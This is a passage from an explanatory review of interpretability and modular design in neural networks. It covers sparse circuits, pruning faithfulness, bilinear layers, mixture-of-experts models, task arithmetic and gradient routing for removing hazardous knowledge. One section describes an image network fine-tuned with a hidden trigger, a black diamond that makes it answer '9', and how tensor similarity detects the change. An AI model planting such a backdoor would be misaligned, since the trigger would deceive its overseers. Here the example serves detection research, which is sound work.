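The researchers then looked for the smallest circuit that could still do each task. The nodes of a circuit are single neurons, single channels of an attention head, and single points where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is one nonzero weight between two nodes. A pruning program learns a mask over the nodes and sets each node it switches off to its mean activation. It stops at a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86% for the correct token.

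The circuits in sparse models had about a sixteenth as many edges as those in dense (unconstrained) models that predicted code equally well. When the researchers ablated the circuit and left the rest of the model in place, the model did very badly at the task.

### Closing a string

Python programmers can write text between single or double quotation marks, as long as both ends match. One sparse model handles this with a circuit of 12 nodes and 9 edges, small enough to describe completely. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) breaks it into four steps:

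1. The opening mark writes to one channel of the residual stream if it is single and to another if it is double.
2. Two neurons in the first layer turn this into two new signals. One is positive for any opening mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
3. Much later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal from there to the current token.
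4. A positive result favours a double closing mark, and a negative result a single one.

Write $t_i$ for the second signal at token $i$ and $\alpha_i$ for the share of attention that token receives. The head outputs

$$\sum_i \alpha_i t_i$$

If the opening mark gets 90% of the attention and $t_i$ is zero everywhere else, the output is 0.9 for a double mark and −0.9 for a single one.

This is close to a contract that a programmer would recognise, but the parts are not quite a module. The two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and closing strings uses only nine of them. Editing these parts could affect other behaviour through the remaining 32. The description also simplifies a little by treating the head's query as constant. When Gao and colleagues made it constant on all kinds of code, the increase in loss was about 18% of the increase from removing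 the query altogether.

### A forecast about long lists

A second circuit decides whether to close a list with `]` or `]]`. Lists in Python can contain other lists, so the model has to know how deeply the current one is nested. A programmer would add one for each opening bracket and subtract one for each closing bracket. The model takes an average instead. It marks each opening bracket, and an attention head that pays equal attention to all $n$ tokens so far computes

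$$\bar b = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} b_i$$

where $b_i$ is 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for any other token. A second head acts as a threshold and produces `]]` only if the average is high enough.

Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A flat list with one opening bracket in ten tokens gives 0.1, so the model correctly writes `]`. A nested list with two in ten gives 0.2, and the model correctly writes `]]`. But if the nested list grows to 20 tokens, the average falls to 0.1, and we would expect the model to write `]` by mistake. A stray opening bracket before a flat list should cause it to write `]]` by mistake, since two brackets in 12 tokens give 0.17.

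The real model made both mistakes. When Gao and colleagues placed a comment containing an unmatched bracket above a flat list, the model closed the list with `]]`. When they made nested lists longer, the signal for depth weakened and the model began to output `]`. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists.

This is one of the better prediction tests in the field. The researchers used the mechanism to predict how the model would fail on a new kind of input, then checked the prediction on the whole model, not just the pruned circuit. Someone who had only seen the model close short lists correctly would have had no reason to expect a bracket in a comment to cause errors. The prediction about long lists is less impressive, because people who know nothing about the circuit might also guess that longer inputs are harder, though they would be less likely to guess that only nested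 lists would be affected.

The experiment didn't include a forecaster without access to the circuit, so the gain from having the circuit can't be calculated. The forecasts also concerned the direction of the errors, not how often they would occur. Gao and colleagues hand-picked the three circuits they studied because these looked simple, and each circuit took about a day of a researcher's time.

The bracket circuit is also harder to isolate than the one for strings. Its six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the parts the researchers left out of the simplified description have another 1,217. The researchers doubt that anyone could have traced the circuit without already knowing which task to look for.

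### Circuits that pruning can invent

Gao and colleagues say that fixing nodes at their averages is an imperfect check. In early experiments, their circuits did much worse under resample ablation.

*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) reports more serious problems. Drori trained sparse and dense transformers on simple English stories and repeated the main comparison. On two tasks, the sparse models did have smaller circuits. On a third, only some of them did, and the difference was smaller.

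Drori then ran the pruning program on a nonsense task, for which the model should have had no circuit. The normal task was to continue a phrase about a man or woman with "he" or "she". The nonsense task was to continue it with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. There is no reason a model trained on stories would have learned this, but pruning found a circuit that did it with over 95% accuracy, using about 30 nodes compared with about ten for the normal task. Pruning can apparently assemble a new behaviour from the available nodes, as Béna and Goodman had warned about trained masks.

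Another experiment used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which the model should continue with "him". Every sentence used for pruning had one man and one woman, so a circuit could choose the right pronoun either by matching the gender of the first name or by taking the opposite gender to the second. The full model also got 81% of sentences right when both names had the same gender, so it must mostly have followed the first rule. Drori ran the pruning program 100 times, and 77 runs reached the required loss. Many of the resulting circuits followed the second rule and almost always failed when both names had the same gender. An engineer who relied on one of those circuits would have a short, clear explanation of how the model chooses pronouns, but it would be wrong.

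Part of the trouble comes from normalisation, a step that rescales the activations before the final prediction. A few nodes may contribute only slightly to the right answer in the full model, but pruning makes the total smaller, so the rescaling amplifies their contribution. When Drori held the scale at its value in the full model, the circuits had to be much larger.

Drori mostly set unneeded nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values, so Drori's findings don't apply exactly to their circuits. Drori thinks that using averages may give more faithful circuits, though the circuits found this way had around 100 nodes even for choosing a pronoun. The criticism is about the pruning and doesn't settle whether sparse training makes networks more readable. One reader suggested pruning against random or adversarial removals, as VPD does. The bracket forecast is better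 supported than the comparison of circuit sizes, because the full model behaved as the circuit implied.

### One weight at a time

Researchers can avoid pruning by studying weights individually. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 candidate rules for when that weight matters. For one weight, the best rule was that it matters when the current word is "import" or "from".

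To score a rule $f$, they put the weight back only where the rule applies, and then only where it doesn't. Write $\Delta$ for the rise in loss when the weight is missing everywhere, $\Delta_f$ for the rise that remains in the first case, and $\Delta_{\neg f}$ for the rise that remains in the second:

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{\Delta_f}{\Delta}, \qquad \text{inverse} = 1 - \frac{\Delta_{\neg f}}{\Delta}$$

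A perfect rule has a recovery of 1 and an inverse of 0. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim accepted a rule if its recovery was at least 0.75, its inverse was at most 0.25, and it applied to no more than half of all tokens. They then tested the rules on ten new samples of text and called a weight robustly interpretable only if its average score on them was reliably high.

| Model | Training text | Passed on the text used to write the rule | Robustly interpretable |
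|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, from Gao and colleagues | Python code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, from Drori | Simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense, from Drori | Simple stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | Mixed text | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages refer to nonzero weights in the feedforward layers. Drori's two models make the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and a training text. The sparse model also has far fewer weights to explain. Of every 1,000 positions in its matrices, about 20 hold a nonzero weight, and two of those weights have a robust rule while 18 don't. In the dense model, 15 of every 1,000 weights have a robust rule and 985 don't.

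The rules describe only when a weight matters, not what it contributes, so they resemble the contracts that VPD gives its subcomponents. Most of them depend only on the current token or its neighbours, so a weight that matters "inside an open string" would count as uninterpretable, and the true shares of interpretable weights could be higher. The pass rates also varied by up to 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the rules, though the ranking of the four models stayed the same. Because the fresh samples came from the same kind of text, nobody knows whether the rules would hold on unfamiliar inputs.

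Ordinary networks may be more readable than the last two rows suggest. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues report that the neurons in feedforward layers form as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders do, and they trace circuits directly through those neurons. If that holds up, ordinary networks may already have part of the benefit of sparse training. But a neuron that is active on few inputs can still have thousands of connections, and people could read the string and bracket circuits off the weights because those circuits had few connections.

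### Layers that can be multiplied out

A network with few connections still contains non-linear steps, where the effect of one input depends on whether the others have pushed a neuron above its threshold. A bilinear layer uses multiplication instead of a threshold:

$$y = D\,(Lx \odot Rx)$$

Here $L$, $R$ and $D$ are weight matrices, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Each output is therefore a sum of products of two inputs, and anyone can calculate the coefficient of every product from the weights. *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (2023) resulted from a search for layers that could be described by tensors, which are tables of numbers with any number of dimensions.

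Take three small bilinear networks that receive $A$, $B$ and a constant 1, and should output 1 if exactly one of $A$ and $B$ is 1. The first has one hidden neuron, which computes $(A-B)(A-B)$. The other two have three hidden neurons each. After multiplying out, the coefficients are:

| Network | $A^2$ | $B^2$ | $AB$ | $A$ | $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(A-B)(A-B)$ | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| $A \cdot A + B \cdot B - 2\,(A \cdot B)$ | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
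| $A \cdot 1 + B \cdot 1 - 2\,(A \cdot B)$ | 0 | 0 | −2 | 1 | 1 |

The first two networks have different weights and different numbers of neurons, but their rows are identical, so they give the same output for every input. The third gives the same output as the first two whenever $A$ and $B$ are 0 or 1, because $0^2 = 0$ and $1^2 = 1$, but it differs elsewhere. For $A = B = 0.5$, it outputs 0.5 and the others output 0. The two circuits in the four-neuron threshold network also gave different outputs for this input, but here we can see the difference in the coefficients without running the networks.

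*When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) turns this into a measure called tensor similarity, which extends the cosine of the angle between two vectors to whole networks. In the example, the cosine is 1 for the first two networks and 0.58 for the first and third, when the coefficient of each mixed product is split evenly between its two orders. Comparing the raw weights would not have shown that the first two are equivalent, and comparing outputs on the four original cases would not have shown that the third is different.

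One of the paper's experiments uses a network that recognises house numbers. After ordinary training, the researchers fine-tuned it to answer "9" whenever a black diamond appeared in a corner of the picture. Its answers to normal pictures barely changed, so comparing those answers gave little sign of the change. Tensor similarity dropped visibly, and a breakdown by digit pointed mainly to the 9. Across four such tasks, including a two-layer transformer trained on text, tensor similarity tracked changes in what the network computed more cleanly than existing measures did. It shows that a function has changed and roughly where, but not what the change means, so someone investigating the altered network would still have to find out that the diamond triggers the "9".

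Depth makes the algebra much harder to use. Two bilinear layers produce products of four inputs and three layers produce products of eight, so a three-layer network with 1,000 inputs has up to $1000^8 = 10^{24}$ coefficients. Programs avoid writing them all out by working through the network layer by layer. *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (2025) does this for a family of networks called χ-nets. Its algorithm orders each layer's hidden dimensions by importance, so researchers can drop the least important and look for simple patterns in the rest. The experiments used small models, and according to the paper, deeper ones will probably have interactions across layers that are harder to interpret.

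Bilinear networks satisfy part of premise 3 by construction, because the behaviour of two connected layers follows exactly from their weights. But an exact formula with trillions of terms is of little use for predicting what a network will do, and it isn't divided into modules. Researchers who advocate these networks still can't interpret a bilinear language model the size of the smallest GPT-2.

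### Meanings fixed in advance

Designers can also decide what the parts will mean before training begins, or skip training altogether. Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues published in 2023, translates programs written in the language RASP into transformer weights. RASP's basic operations correspond to what a transformer's layers can do, such as selecting tokens and averaging a value over them. The first stage of the bracket circuit would be a very short RASP program that selects every token so far, gives opening brackets a value of 1 and other tokens 0, and takes the average.

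A programmer who compiles a program into a transformer knows what each part of the network does. As Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out, the network's readability comes from the compiler, so it isn't evidence that training can produce readable networks. The network also can't do anything its programmer couldn't already write as a program, which rules out most of the tasks people use language models for. Compiled transformers are mainly useful for checking interpretability methods against a known answer, as Miller and colleagues did with theirs.

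Friedman, Wettig and Chen tried to get a readable program without having to write it by hand. Their Transformer Programs, also from 2023, are transformers restricted so that the trained network can be converted into ordinary code. Training chooses among programs of a certain form, and people can debug the result like any other program. But a program with thousands of automatically chosen rules can still be as hard to follow as a table of weights.

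Concept bottlenecks fix less of the design. The network first has to give scores to a list of concepts with names, and then compute its answer from those scores alone, usually as a weighted sum:

$$y = \sum_j w_j\, c_j(x)$$

Suppose a system for restaurant reviews gives "praises the food" a score of 0.9 and "complains about the service" a score of 0.8, with weights of 2 and −1. The weighted sum is $1.8 - 0.8 = 1$, so the system rates the review as positive. This last step is fully specified, so an engineer who thinks service should count for more can change one weight and know exactly how the result will change for any given scores.

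Researchers applied this idea to language models in 2025 and 2026, but it suits classification better than writing. No manageable list of concepts contains enough information to choose the next word of a story, so a model that writes needs a second, unlabeled channel, and the contract doesn't cover what passes through it. An ordinary network still computes the scores. The score for "complains about the service" might also rise for reviews that mention a long wait for a table, or carry other information that happened to help during training, so researchers have to test whether each score measures what its label describes.

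### What readability costs

Weight-sparse transformers come closest to being both trained and readable, but Gao and colleagues estimate that they take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. A developer with a fixed budget would therefore get a model that ordinary training could produce for 0.1% to 1% of the money. Filan and Shah had doubts about even a one-time hundredfold cost, and this overhead recurs every time somebody uses the model.

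Much of the overhead comes from hardware. The fast circuits in a graphics chip multiply solid blocks of numbers, so if one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, 999 out of 1,000 multiplications are by zero. The chip can skip the zeros by using its more flexible circuits, but on Nvidia's H100 these perform about 60 trillion operations a second, compared with 989 trillion for the fast ones. A chip designed for sparse networks would help, but Gao and colleagues argue that it could never be as fast as one designed for dense networks, because wires that can connect any number to any other take up space. Better training methods could reduce the rest of the overhead, since many neurons currently end up doing nothing.

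When the researchers made a model wider without allowing it more nonzero weights, it predicted code better and its circuits became smaller. The models in this comparison had between 0.9 and 14.8 million nonzero weights. Beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, the researchers had difficulty keeping the circuits readable, and Qwen3-235B has thousands of times more weights than that. Training for longer also made the models better at predicting code but generally made their circuits larger.

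Bilinear networks have far less overhead. *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* reports competitive accuracy for χ-nets, and bilinear transformers have roughly matched standard ones up to about the size of GPT-2. However, they do worse when training data are scarce, and nobody has shown that they match standard ones at the largest sizes. Premise 4 therefore looks plausible for networks that are easy to analyse mathematically, but not yet for networks whose individual parts people can read. A company that needs a small model for a narrow job might still accept a hundredfold overhead, since the total can still fit its budget.

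To get around the cost, Gao and colleagues propose keeping the dense model in use and training a sparse one to explain it. They connect the two with "bridges", small networks placed before every attention and feedforward layer. One half of each bridge translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and the other half does the reverse. Training runs computations that start in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other, and penalises any difference from the dense model's predictions. With $L$ bridges there are $2^L$ ways to mix the two models. The researchers trained only on mixtures that cross over once, so there is less reason to expect the models to match when a computation crosses back and forth.

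Bridges also allow edits. Suppose that a channel in the sparse model has activation $a$ and would have activation $a'$ if some property of the text were different. The corresponding change to the dense model's activations is

$$s\,(a' - a)\,r$$

where $r$ is the direction that the bridge assigns to the channel and $s$ is a strength between 0 and 1. In a sparse model bridged to a four-layer dense one, Gao and colleagues found a channel for the type of quotation mark. They gave the dense model text that began with a double mark and shifted its activations as if the mark were single. The probability of a single closing mark rose steeply. A second edit was meant to make the model treat a line that began with "return" as if it began with "while". It worked in the same direction but less strongly.

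Both edits had the intended effect, but Gao and colleagues did not measure what else changed, so this is only half of an edit test. A bridged model could also reach the dense model's answers through different computations, particularly on inputs unlike those used in training. Gao and colleagues suggest training such models only on narrow, important kinds of text, such as examples of deception or refusal. That would take much less compute, but the explanation would cover only the situations somebody had thought to include.

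## Joining parts that were trained separately

Readable networks still take a lot of resources to build, but a part of a network can be useful even if no one can read its weights, just as a programmer can call Parnas's CHAR function without seeing its code.

When engineers have tested swapping or combining separately trained parts, they have so far mostly measured benchmark scores. These are averages over familiar kinds of question, so engineers can't tell from them how a part will behave on an unusual one.

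### Experts that are not modules

Many large language models already seem to consist of parts. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many small feedforward networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. If $p_i(x)$ is the router's score for expert $E_i$ on the activations $x$, the layer outputs

$$y = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{top } k} p_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

Ordinary training of a mixture-of-experts model doesn't produce one expert for maths and another for law. The experts and the router learn together from a single loss, so each expert adapts to what the others do, and nobody specifies a job for any of them. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, trained such a model with 128 experts per layer, of which eight are active for any token. When they grouped tokens by the experts that processed them, they found groups such as prepositions, proper names and definite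 articles. A page of maths contains all of these, so it needs experts from all over the model. Keeping only the 32 experts per layer most relevant to a subject lowered scores on exam questions in that subject by about 10 percentage points, and keeping 16 lowered them by about 15.

The researchers then trained a second model with one extra rule. For each document, the router first selects a pool of experts, then sends every token in the document only to experts in that pool. Since most documents keep to one subject, groups of experts came to specialise in subjects such as health or US politics, although nobody had labelled the documents. Keeping 32 experts now lowered scores by about 1 point, and keeping 16 lowered them by about 3. The complete model scored slightly below the ordinary one on four of five sets of tests, for instance 12.0 against 13.9 on school maths problems.

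In a small test, Wang and colleagues also took out a group of 32 experts, fine-tuned it separately and put it back. The full model improved but didn't perform as well as the group had by itself, possibly because the router could again send tokens to the other 96 experts, which had not changed.

### Experts trained apart

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025), from the non-profit institute Ai2, goes further and combines experts that different organisations have trained on data they can't share. It starts with a model of 7 billion weights trained on public web text. Each data owner receives a copy and adds a second expert beside the original feedforward network in every layer. The original expert and the attention layers stay frozen while the new expert trains on the owner's data. Because all the new experts are trained alongside the same frozen public expert, they are fairly compatible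 with one another even though they were trained separately.

The router also has to work without joint training. Each expert $i$ comes with its own list of numbers $r_i$, and its score for a token is $r_i \cdot x$. Anyone can build a router for any set of experts by stacking their lists. During training, each new expert is scored against only the public one, so Shi and colleagues subtract a small amount from its score to keep the router from choosing it too often over the others. They can also tune the finished router on public texts that resemble the owners' data.

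Experts combine much better when they are trained alongside a frozen partner. In an experiment with four experts, the combined model scored 51.5 on maths with this training, slightly above the 50.4 of the maths expert by itself, and only 19.3 without it.

The final version combines the public model with seven experts. These are some of its scores after router tuning:

| Test | Public model | Best new expert by itself | Combined model |
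|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 8.2 | 53.1 (maths) | 48.5 |
| Programming | 1.1 | 21.0 (code) | 17.2 |
| Writing poems | 47.8 | 67.5 (creative writing) | 62.2 |
| Writing news | 76.0 | 77.7 (news) | 80.7 |
| Scientific literature | 48.1 | 52.0 (academic papers) | 54.3 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 55.9 | 56.5 (educational text) | 60.4 |

Shi and colleagues published no forecasts, but their scores allow a rough combination test. A simple prediction would have been that the combined model matches the best of its parts, including the public model, on each group of tests. Across all 11 groups, that prediction is off by 3.1 points on average, compared with 10.0 for a prediction that the new experts would change nothing. The combined model's scores can therefore be predicted fairly well from those of its parts. It fell short of its best part only on maths, programming and poetry, the three areas where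 a specialist had the largest lead over the public model.

To remove an expert, a user deletes its weights and its list in the router. When the researchers removed the news expert, the model became worse at writing news and barely changed on other tasks. Deleting an expert also removes the influence of its data, because the other experts never trained on it. The system's design guarantees this, though the optional tuning weakens the guarantee a little because it adjusts all the router's lists together. Deletion doesn't guarantee that the model loses the expert's ability, however. The public model scored 76.0 on writing news before it had a news expert, so deleting that expert can't make the model unable to write news.

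FlexOlmo also gives premise 4 some support. A four-expert version averaged 47.8, compared with 46.3 for a mixture-of-experts model trained jointly with the same amount of computation. The joint model reached 51.5 when trained on all the data, which took twice as much computation.

Memory is a bigger problem, since each expert is about as large as the feedforward layers of a complete model. Ai2's *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026) describes how a Danish group replaced most of the experts with low-rank adapters, which are compact approximations of what a full-size expert has learned. The group's paper, *FlexMoRE* (2026), reports 67% fewer weights and better performance. Tasks that depend on reasoning needed larger adapters than those that depend on knowledge, so engineers who want to shrink an expert have to know which kind of task it handles.

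### Replacing one expert

Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) tried a similar design in *Train Separately, Merge Together* for the later stages of training, in which a model learns to follow instructions, use tools and refuse dangerous requests. The frozen interface was too restrictive for these stages. Tool use relies on new special tokens, and an expert trained with the token tables frozen scored 20.3 on tool use, about the same as a model with no tool-use training. With the tables unfrozen, it scored 46.4. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, also required changes to the attention layers. The researchers therefore let each expert change its own copy of the shared layers, averaged the copies when they combined the experts, and then trained a new router on 5% of the fine-tuning data.

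Their model contains the original feedforward network and experts for maths, code, tool use and safety. To see whether one expert could be upgraded without retraining the others, they replaced an early version of the code expert with a better one, and did the same for maths.

| Expert replaced | Gain when tested by itself | Gain in the combined model | Largest change in another category |
|---|---|---|---|
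| Code | 20.7 | 16.5 | 1.9 (chat) |
| Maths | 13.9 | 13.0 | 1.1 (safety) |

These are among the best results for any trained part of a language model in an exchange test. Four fifths of the gain in code and nearly all of the gain in maths carried over, with small side effects. However, the exchange also affected other parts of the system, since the router needed retraining and the averaged layers presumably changed.

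Adding an expert had less predictable effects. Adding the maths expert to the original model raised its safety score from 51.3 to 69.5 and lowered its chat score from 48.9 to 43.4. Someone who knew only that the expert did maths would not have expected either change. The safety gain probably came from general fine-tuning data the researchers had mixed into the maths training, since an expert fine-tuned on maths alone scored 43.2 on safety.

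With all four experts in place, the chat score had fallen to 38.7. That drop was easier to foresee, because the four experts had scored between 38.1 and 42.5 on chat when tested separately. A useful contract for an expert has to cover everything the expert affects, which its name doesn't reliably indicate.

Morrison and colleagues also limited how many of the five experts could run for each token. The model scored 56.2 on maths with all five running, 55.1 with four, 19.5 with three and 23.4 with two. Yet a model made of only the original network and the maths expert scores 55.8. The maths ability is in the combined model, but the router doesn't reliably select the two experts that provide it. The encouraging results in the table above come from a system in which every expert contributes to every token, so the experts are less separate than they appear in the architecture diagram.

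Replacing the original network is harder still. Every expert learned to work beside it, so a new version would require retraining them all.

### Adding differences between weights

Some researchers do without a router and combine models by arithmetic on their weights. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) starts from a model with weights $\theta_0$ and a copy fine-tuned on task $t$, with weights $\theta_t$. The difference between them is called a task vector:

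$$\tau_t = \theta_t - \theta_0, \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_0 + \lambda \sum_t \tau_t$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the strength of the change. Adding the vectors for several tasks is supposed to give one model that can do them all, and subtracting one is supposed to remove an ability. People have also built vectors for new tasks by analogy. If the new task relates to A as B relates to C, then $\tau_A + (\tau_B - \tau_C)$ may work for it, as *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) explains.

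Take a model with only two weights, $\theta_0 = (1, 1)$, whose output is the dot product of its weights and its input. On task A the input is $(1, 0)$, and the output should rise from 1 to 3. On task B the input is $(0, 1)$, and the output should fall from 1 to −1. Fine-tuning gives

$$\tau_A = (2, 0), \qquad \tau_B = (0, -2), \qquad \theta_0 + \tau_A + \tau_B = (3, -1)$$

The merged model outputs 3 on A and −1 on B, as intended, because the two inputs are at right angles and neither vector affects the other task.

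Now suppose B's input is $(0.6, 0.8)$ and its output should again fall by 2. Gradient descent changes this model's weights along the input, so $\tau_B = (-1.2, -1.6)$. On task A, the merged model outputs $3 - 1.2 = 1.8$ instead of 3. This is the same kind of interference that occurs between overlapping features.

Real networks are not linear, so the effects of two task vectors may fail to add up at all. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) proposes a condition under which they do, at least approximately. At full strength, the merged weights lie halfway between two models that each contain one task vector at double strength:

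$$\theta_0 + \tau_A + \tau_B = \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta_0 + 2\tau_A) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta_0 + 2\tau_B)$$

If the activations of the merged model also lie about halfway between those of the other two, an engineer can predict the merged model's outputs. In the example, the two models output 5 and −1.4 on task A, so the merged model should output about 1.8. The interference is predictable but still there. To get 3 on task A, the engineer also needs task vectors that don't change the model's outputs on each other's inputs.

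Researchers usually measure interference by dividing the merged model's accuracy on each task by that of a model fine-tuned on the task alone. To test subtraction, *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) looks for the lowest accuracy on the unwanted task while the model keeps at least 95% of its performance on a control task, which limits the edit's side effects.

By the first measure, merging large language models has worked poorly. Shi and colleagues averaged the weights of their separately trained models, and the merged model scored 17.5 on maths and 8.2 on code, which is 35% and 37% of what the specialists scored. Some of that loss is dilution, since averaging $n$ models is the same as task arithmetic with $\lambda = 1/n$. Morrison and colleagues averaged models that had each trained at length on a different subject, and the merged model's overall score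 was 6.5, far below the 31.3 of the model they had all started from. When they left out the long middle stage of training, the averaged model scored 36.9. They think the long training moved the models too far apart. *Escaping Optimization Stagnation* (2025) also describes current ways of combining task vectors as falling short of the ideal of a merged model about as good as each specialist.

### One module for each class

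Rajan's laboratory works with classifiers, where the interface between parts can be much simpler. Rangeet Pan and Rajan first divided trained networks into modules in 2020, and extended the idea to image recognition in *Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules* (2021). Two years later, Sayem Mohammad Imtiaz and colleagues in the same group divided recurrent networks, which process their input over several steps. When each class has its own module, the module takes a picture and returns a score, so the interface is nearly as narrow as CHAR's.

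Accuracy on test pictures can be a misleading measure of such modules. If all ten digits are equally common, a module for the digit 3 that always answers "no" is right 90% of the time. Modules from different networks may also use different scales. Suppose that the module for 3 gives a real 3 a score of 0.9 and an 8 a score of 0.6, while the module for 8, which comes from a network that tends to give lower scores, gives a real 8 only 0.5. Each module can be perfectly accurate with its own threshold, but if they are combined and the highest score wins, they will classify every 8 as a 3. Their contracts would have to specify what a score means as well as which class it refers to.

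High accuracy in the assembled classifier doesn't show that every module is good either, because good modules can make up for a bad one, as they did in the one successful decomposition by Lee and colleagues.

### Choosing where knowledge is stored

Engineers who only want to remove an ability don't need it to work anywhere else, but they need to know which weights contain it. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) choose those weights in advance. The network runs normally on each training example, but a mask then blocks the resulting weight changes in some parts of the network. The mask depends on the example, so the developer controls which data can change which part.

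Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then reconstruct them. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to the first 16 numbers and 5 to 9 to the other 16. To check the split, they trained a separate network to reconstruct the pictures from the second half alone. It could reconstruct 5 to 9, but for 0 to 4 it produced almost the same picture every time. By contrast, an ordinary network trained on only one set of digits could also encode the other set quite well.

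Cloud and colleagues trained a language model to route the word "California" to a single number in the residual stream. Other words that nobody had routed, such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", also became associated with that number. They call this absorption. It helps developers remove a dangerous ability, because they will never find and label every relevant text. But it also means that the part contains more than the developer routed to it, which makes its contents harder to specify.

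Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version, called selective gradient masking. They reserve a small set of weights for the knowledge they may want to remove and treat the training text in three ways:

| Training text | What runs | Which weights change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target subject | The whole network | Only the reserved weights |
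| Labelled as other subjects | The network with the reserved weights at zero | Only the other weights |
| Unlabelled | The whole network | All weights |

After training, they permanently set the reserved weights to zero. The second row prepares the rest of the network to work without those weights.

They first tried to remove Spanish from a small model trained on English and Spanish stories, and deliberately left some of the Spanish unlabelled to see how much would leak into the other weights. In one run, the model saw 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish. After the removal, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it, so the leakage was

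$$\frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.7\%$$

Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled. Smaller models leaked more. Absorption again seems to have kept leakage low, since unlabelled Spanish changed the reserved weights much more than unlabelled English did.

For a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. This masked model was worse at predicting text about biology than models that had never seen the articles labelled as biology, probably because those models had still seen articles on medicine and chemistry, which contain some biology. They then fine-tuned each model on biology to see how quickly it would recover. The masked model needed 350 steps, as many as a model trained without any articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment. A model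 that had learned biology normally and then gone through a standard unlearning procedure needed 50.

The masked model was also slightly worse on general subjects, by about as much as if it had received 5% less computation. This loss is small, and on the whole the method does well on the edit test. But the models were tiny, and the researchers measured how well they predicted text, not whether they could help with a dangerous task. The researchers also expect that a user could still supply the missing knowledge in a prompt. A tendency to deceive users would be harder to label than a subject such as biology, because it could appear in texts about anything.

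Both experiments trained a model from scratch. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) instead adds new, removable experts to an existing mixture-of-experts model and trains them on hazardous text. The old experts train on general text with the new ones switched off, so that their existing hazardous knowledge fades. Training on either kind of text also changes the router, so this shared part could carry traces of both.

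### Readable connections

In nearly all of these language models, the parts exchange long lists of numbers that have no stated meaning. FlexOlmo's experts, for example, each receive and return 4,096 numbers per token. Schuler, Scotti and Mirandola (2026), in *Beyond Monolithic Models*, propose that the networks in an AI system should instead communicate through "symbolic seams", which people and ordinary programs can check. A seam $\phi$ takes an input of a declared type and the current version $v$ of a set of rules $C$, and produces three things:

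$$\phi : T_{\text{in}} \times C^{(v)} \rightarrow T_{\text{out}} \times \text{Status} \times \text{Trace}$$

The status shows whether the input satisfied the rules, and the trace records which version of the rules applied and what evidence the seam used.

Their example is an office assistant that answers questions and starts procedures such as approvals. Suppose a language model reads an e-mail and fills in a purchase request with fields for the supplier, the amount and the approving manager. A rule requires a manager's approval for any purchase above €5,000, so the seam blocks a request for €6,000 if the manager field is empty. If the company lowers the limit to €3,000, someone edits one line and repeats the tests for that seam. The company can also replace the language model without rewriting the rule, if the new model fills in the same form.

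A seam can't check whether the model copied the right amount from the e-mail. Schuler and colleagues acknowledge that a seam makes only the declared interface checkable, not all the reasoning that follows. A contract might also include a statistical guarantee, for example that the model is right in 80% of the cases where it reports 80% confidence, but nobody can check that from a single request. How to write checkable contracts for such variable outputs is one of their open questions. If the form has a free-text field for comments, the first network can also pass almost anything to the second through it, and the seam will accept it as valid text.

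The proposal is a position paper without experiments, so it is unknown how much performance is lost by training the parts separately. Schuler and colleagues accept that training everything together can work better, because the parts can then rely on one another in ways not specified in any interface. The closest evidence is the flower detector built from small networks for petals and disks, which was clearly less accurate than an ordinary network. The loss will probably depend on how much of the information the second network needs can fit on a form. A purchasing system needs little beyond the supplier, the amount and the approval, but a network that replies to an angry customer would miss a lot if it received only the order number and the type of complaint.

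## Whether predictable parts make a predictable whole

A symbolic interface between networks lets people check what passes between them. But even if every network and form satisfies its contract, people still have to work out what the assembled system will do. Some AI safety researchers doubt that understanding the parts helps much with this, and their main example is the neural network.

### Understood transistors, opaque networks

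According to one argument, interpretability does not compose, so people can understand every part of a system without understanding the whole. Engineers know how a transistor switches current, how to wire transistors into a processor and memory, how to write machine code for the processor, how to write a compiler for a more convenient language, and how to program and train a neural network in that language. They therefore understand every low-level part of a running network and how the parts connect, but they can't explain what the trained network is doing.

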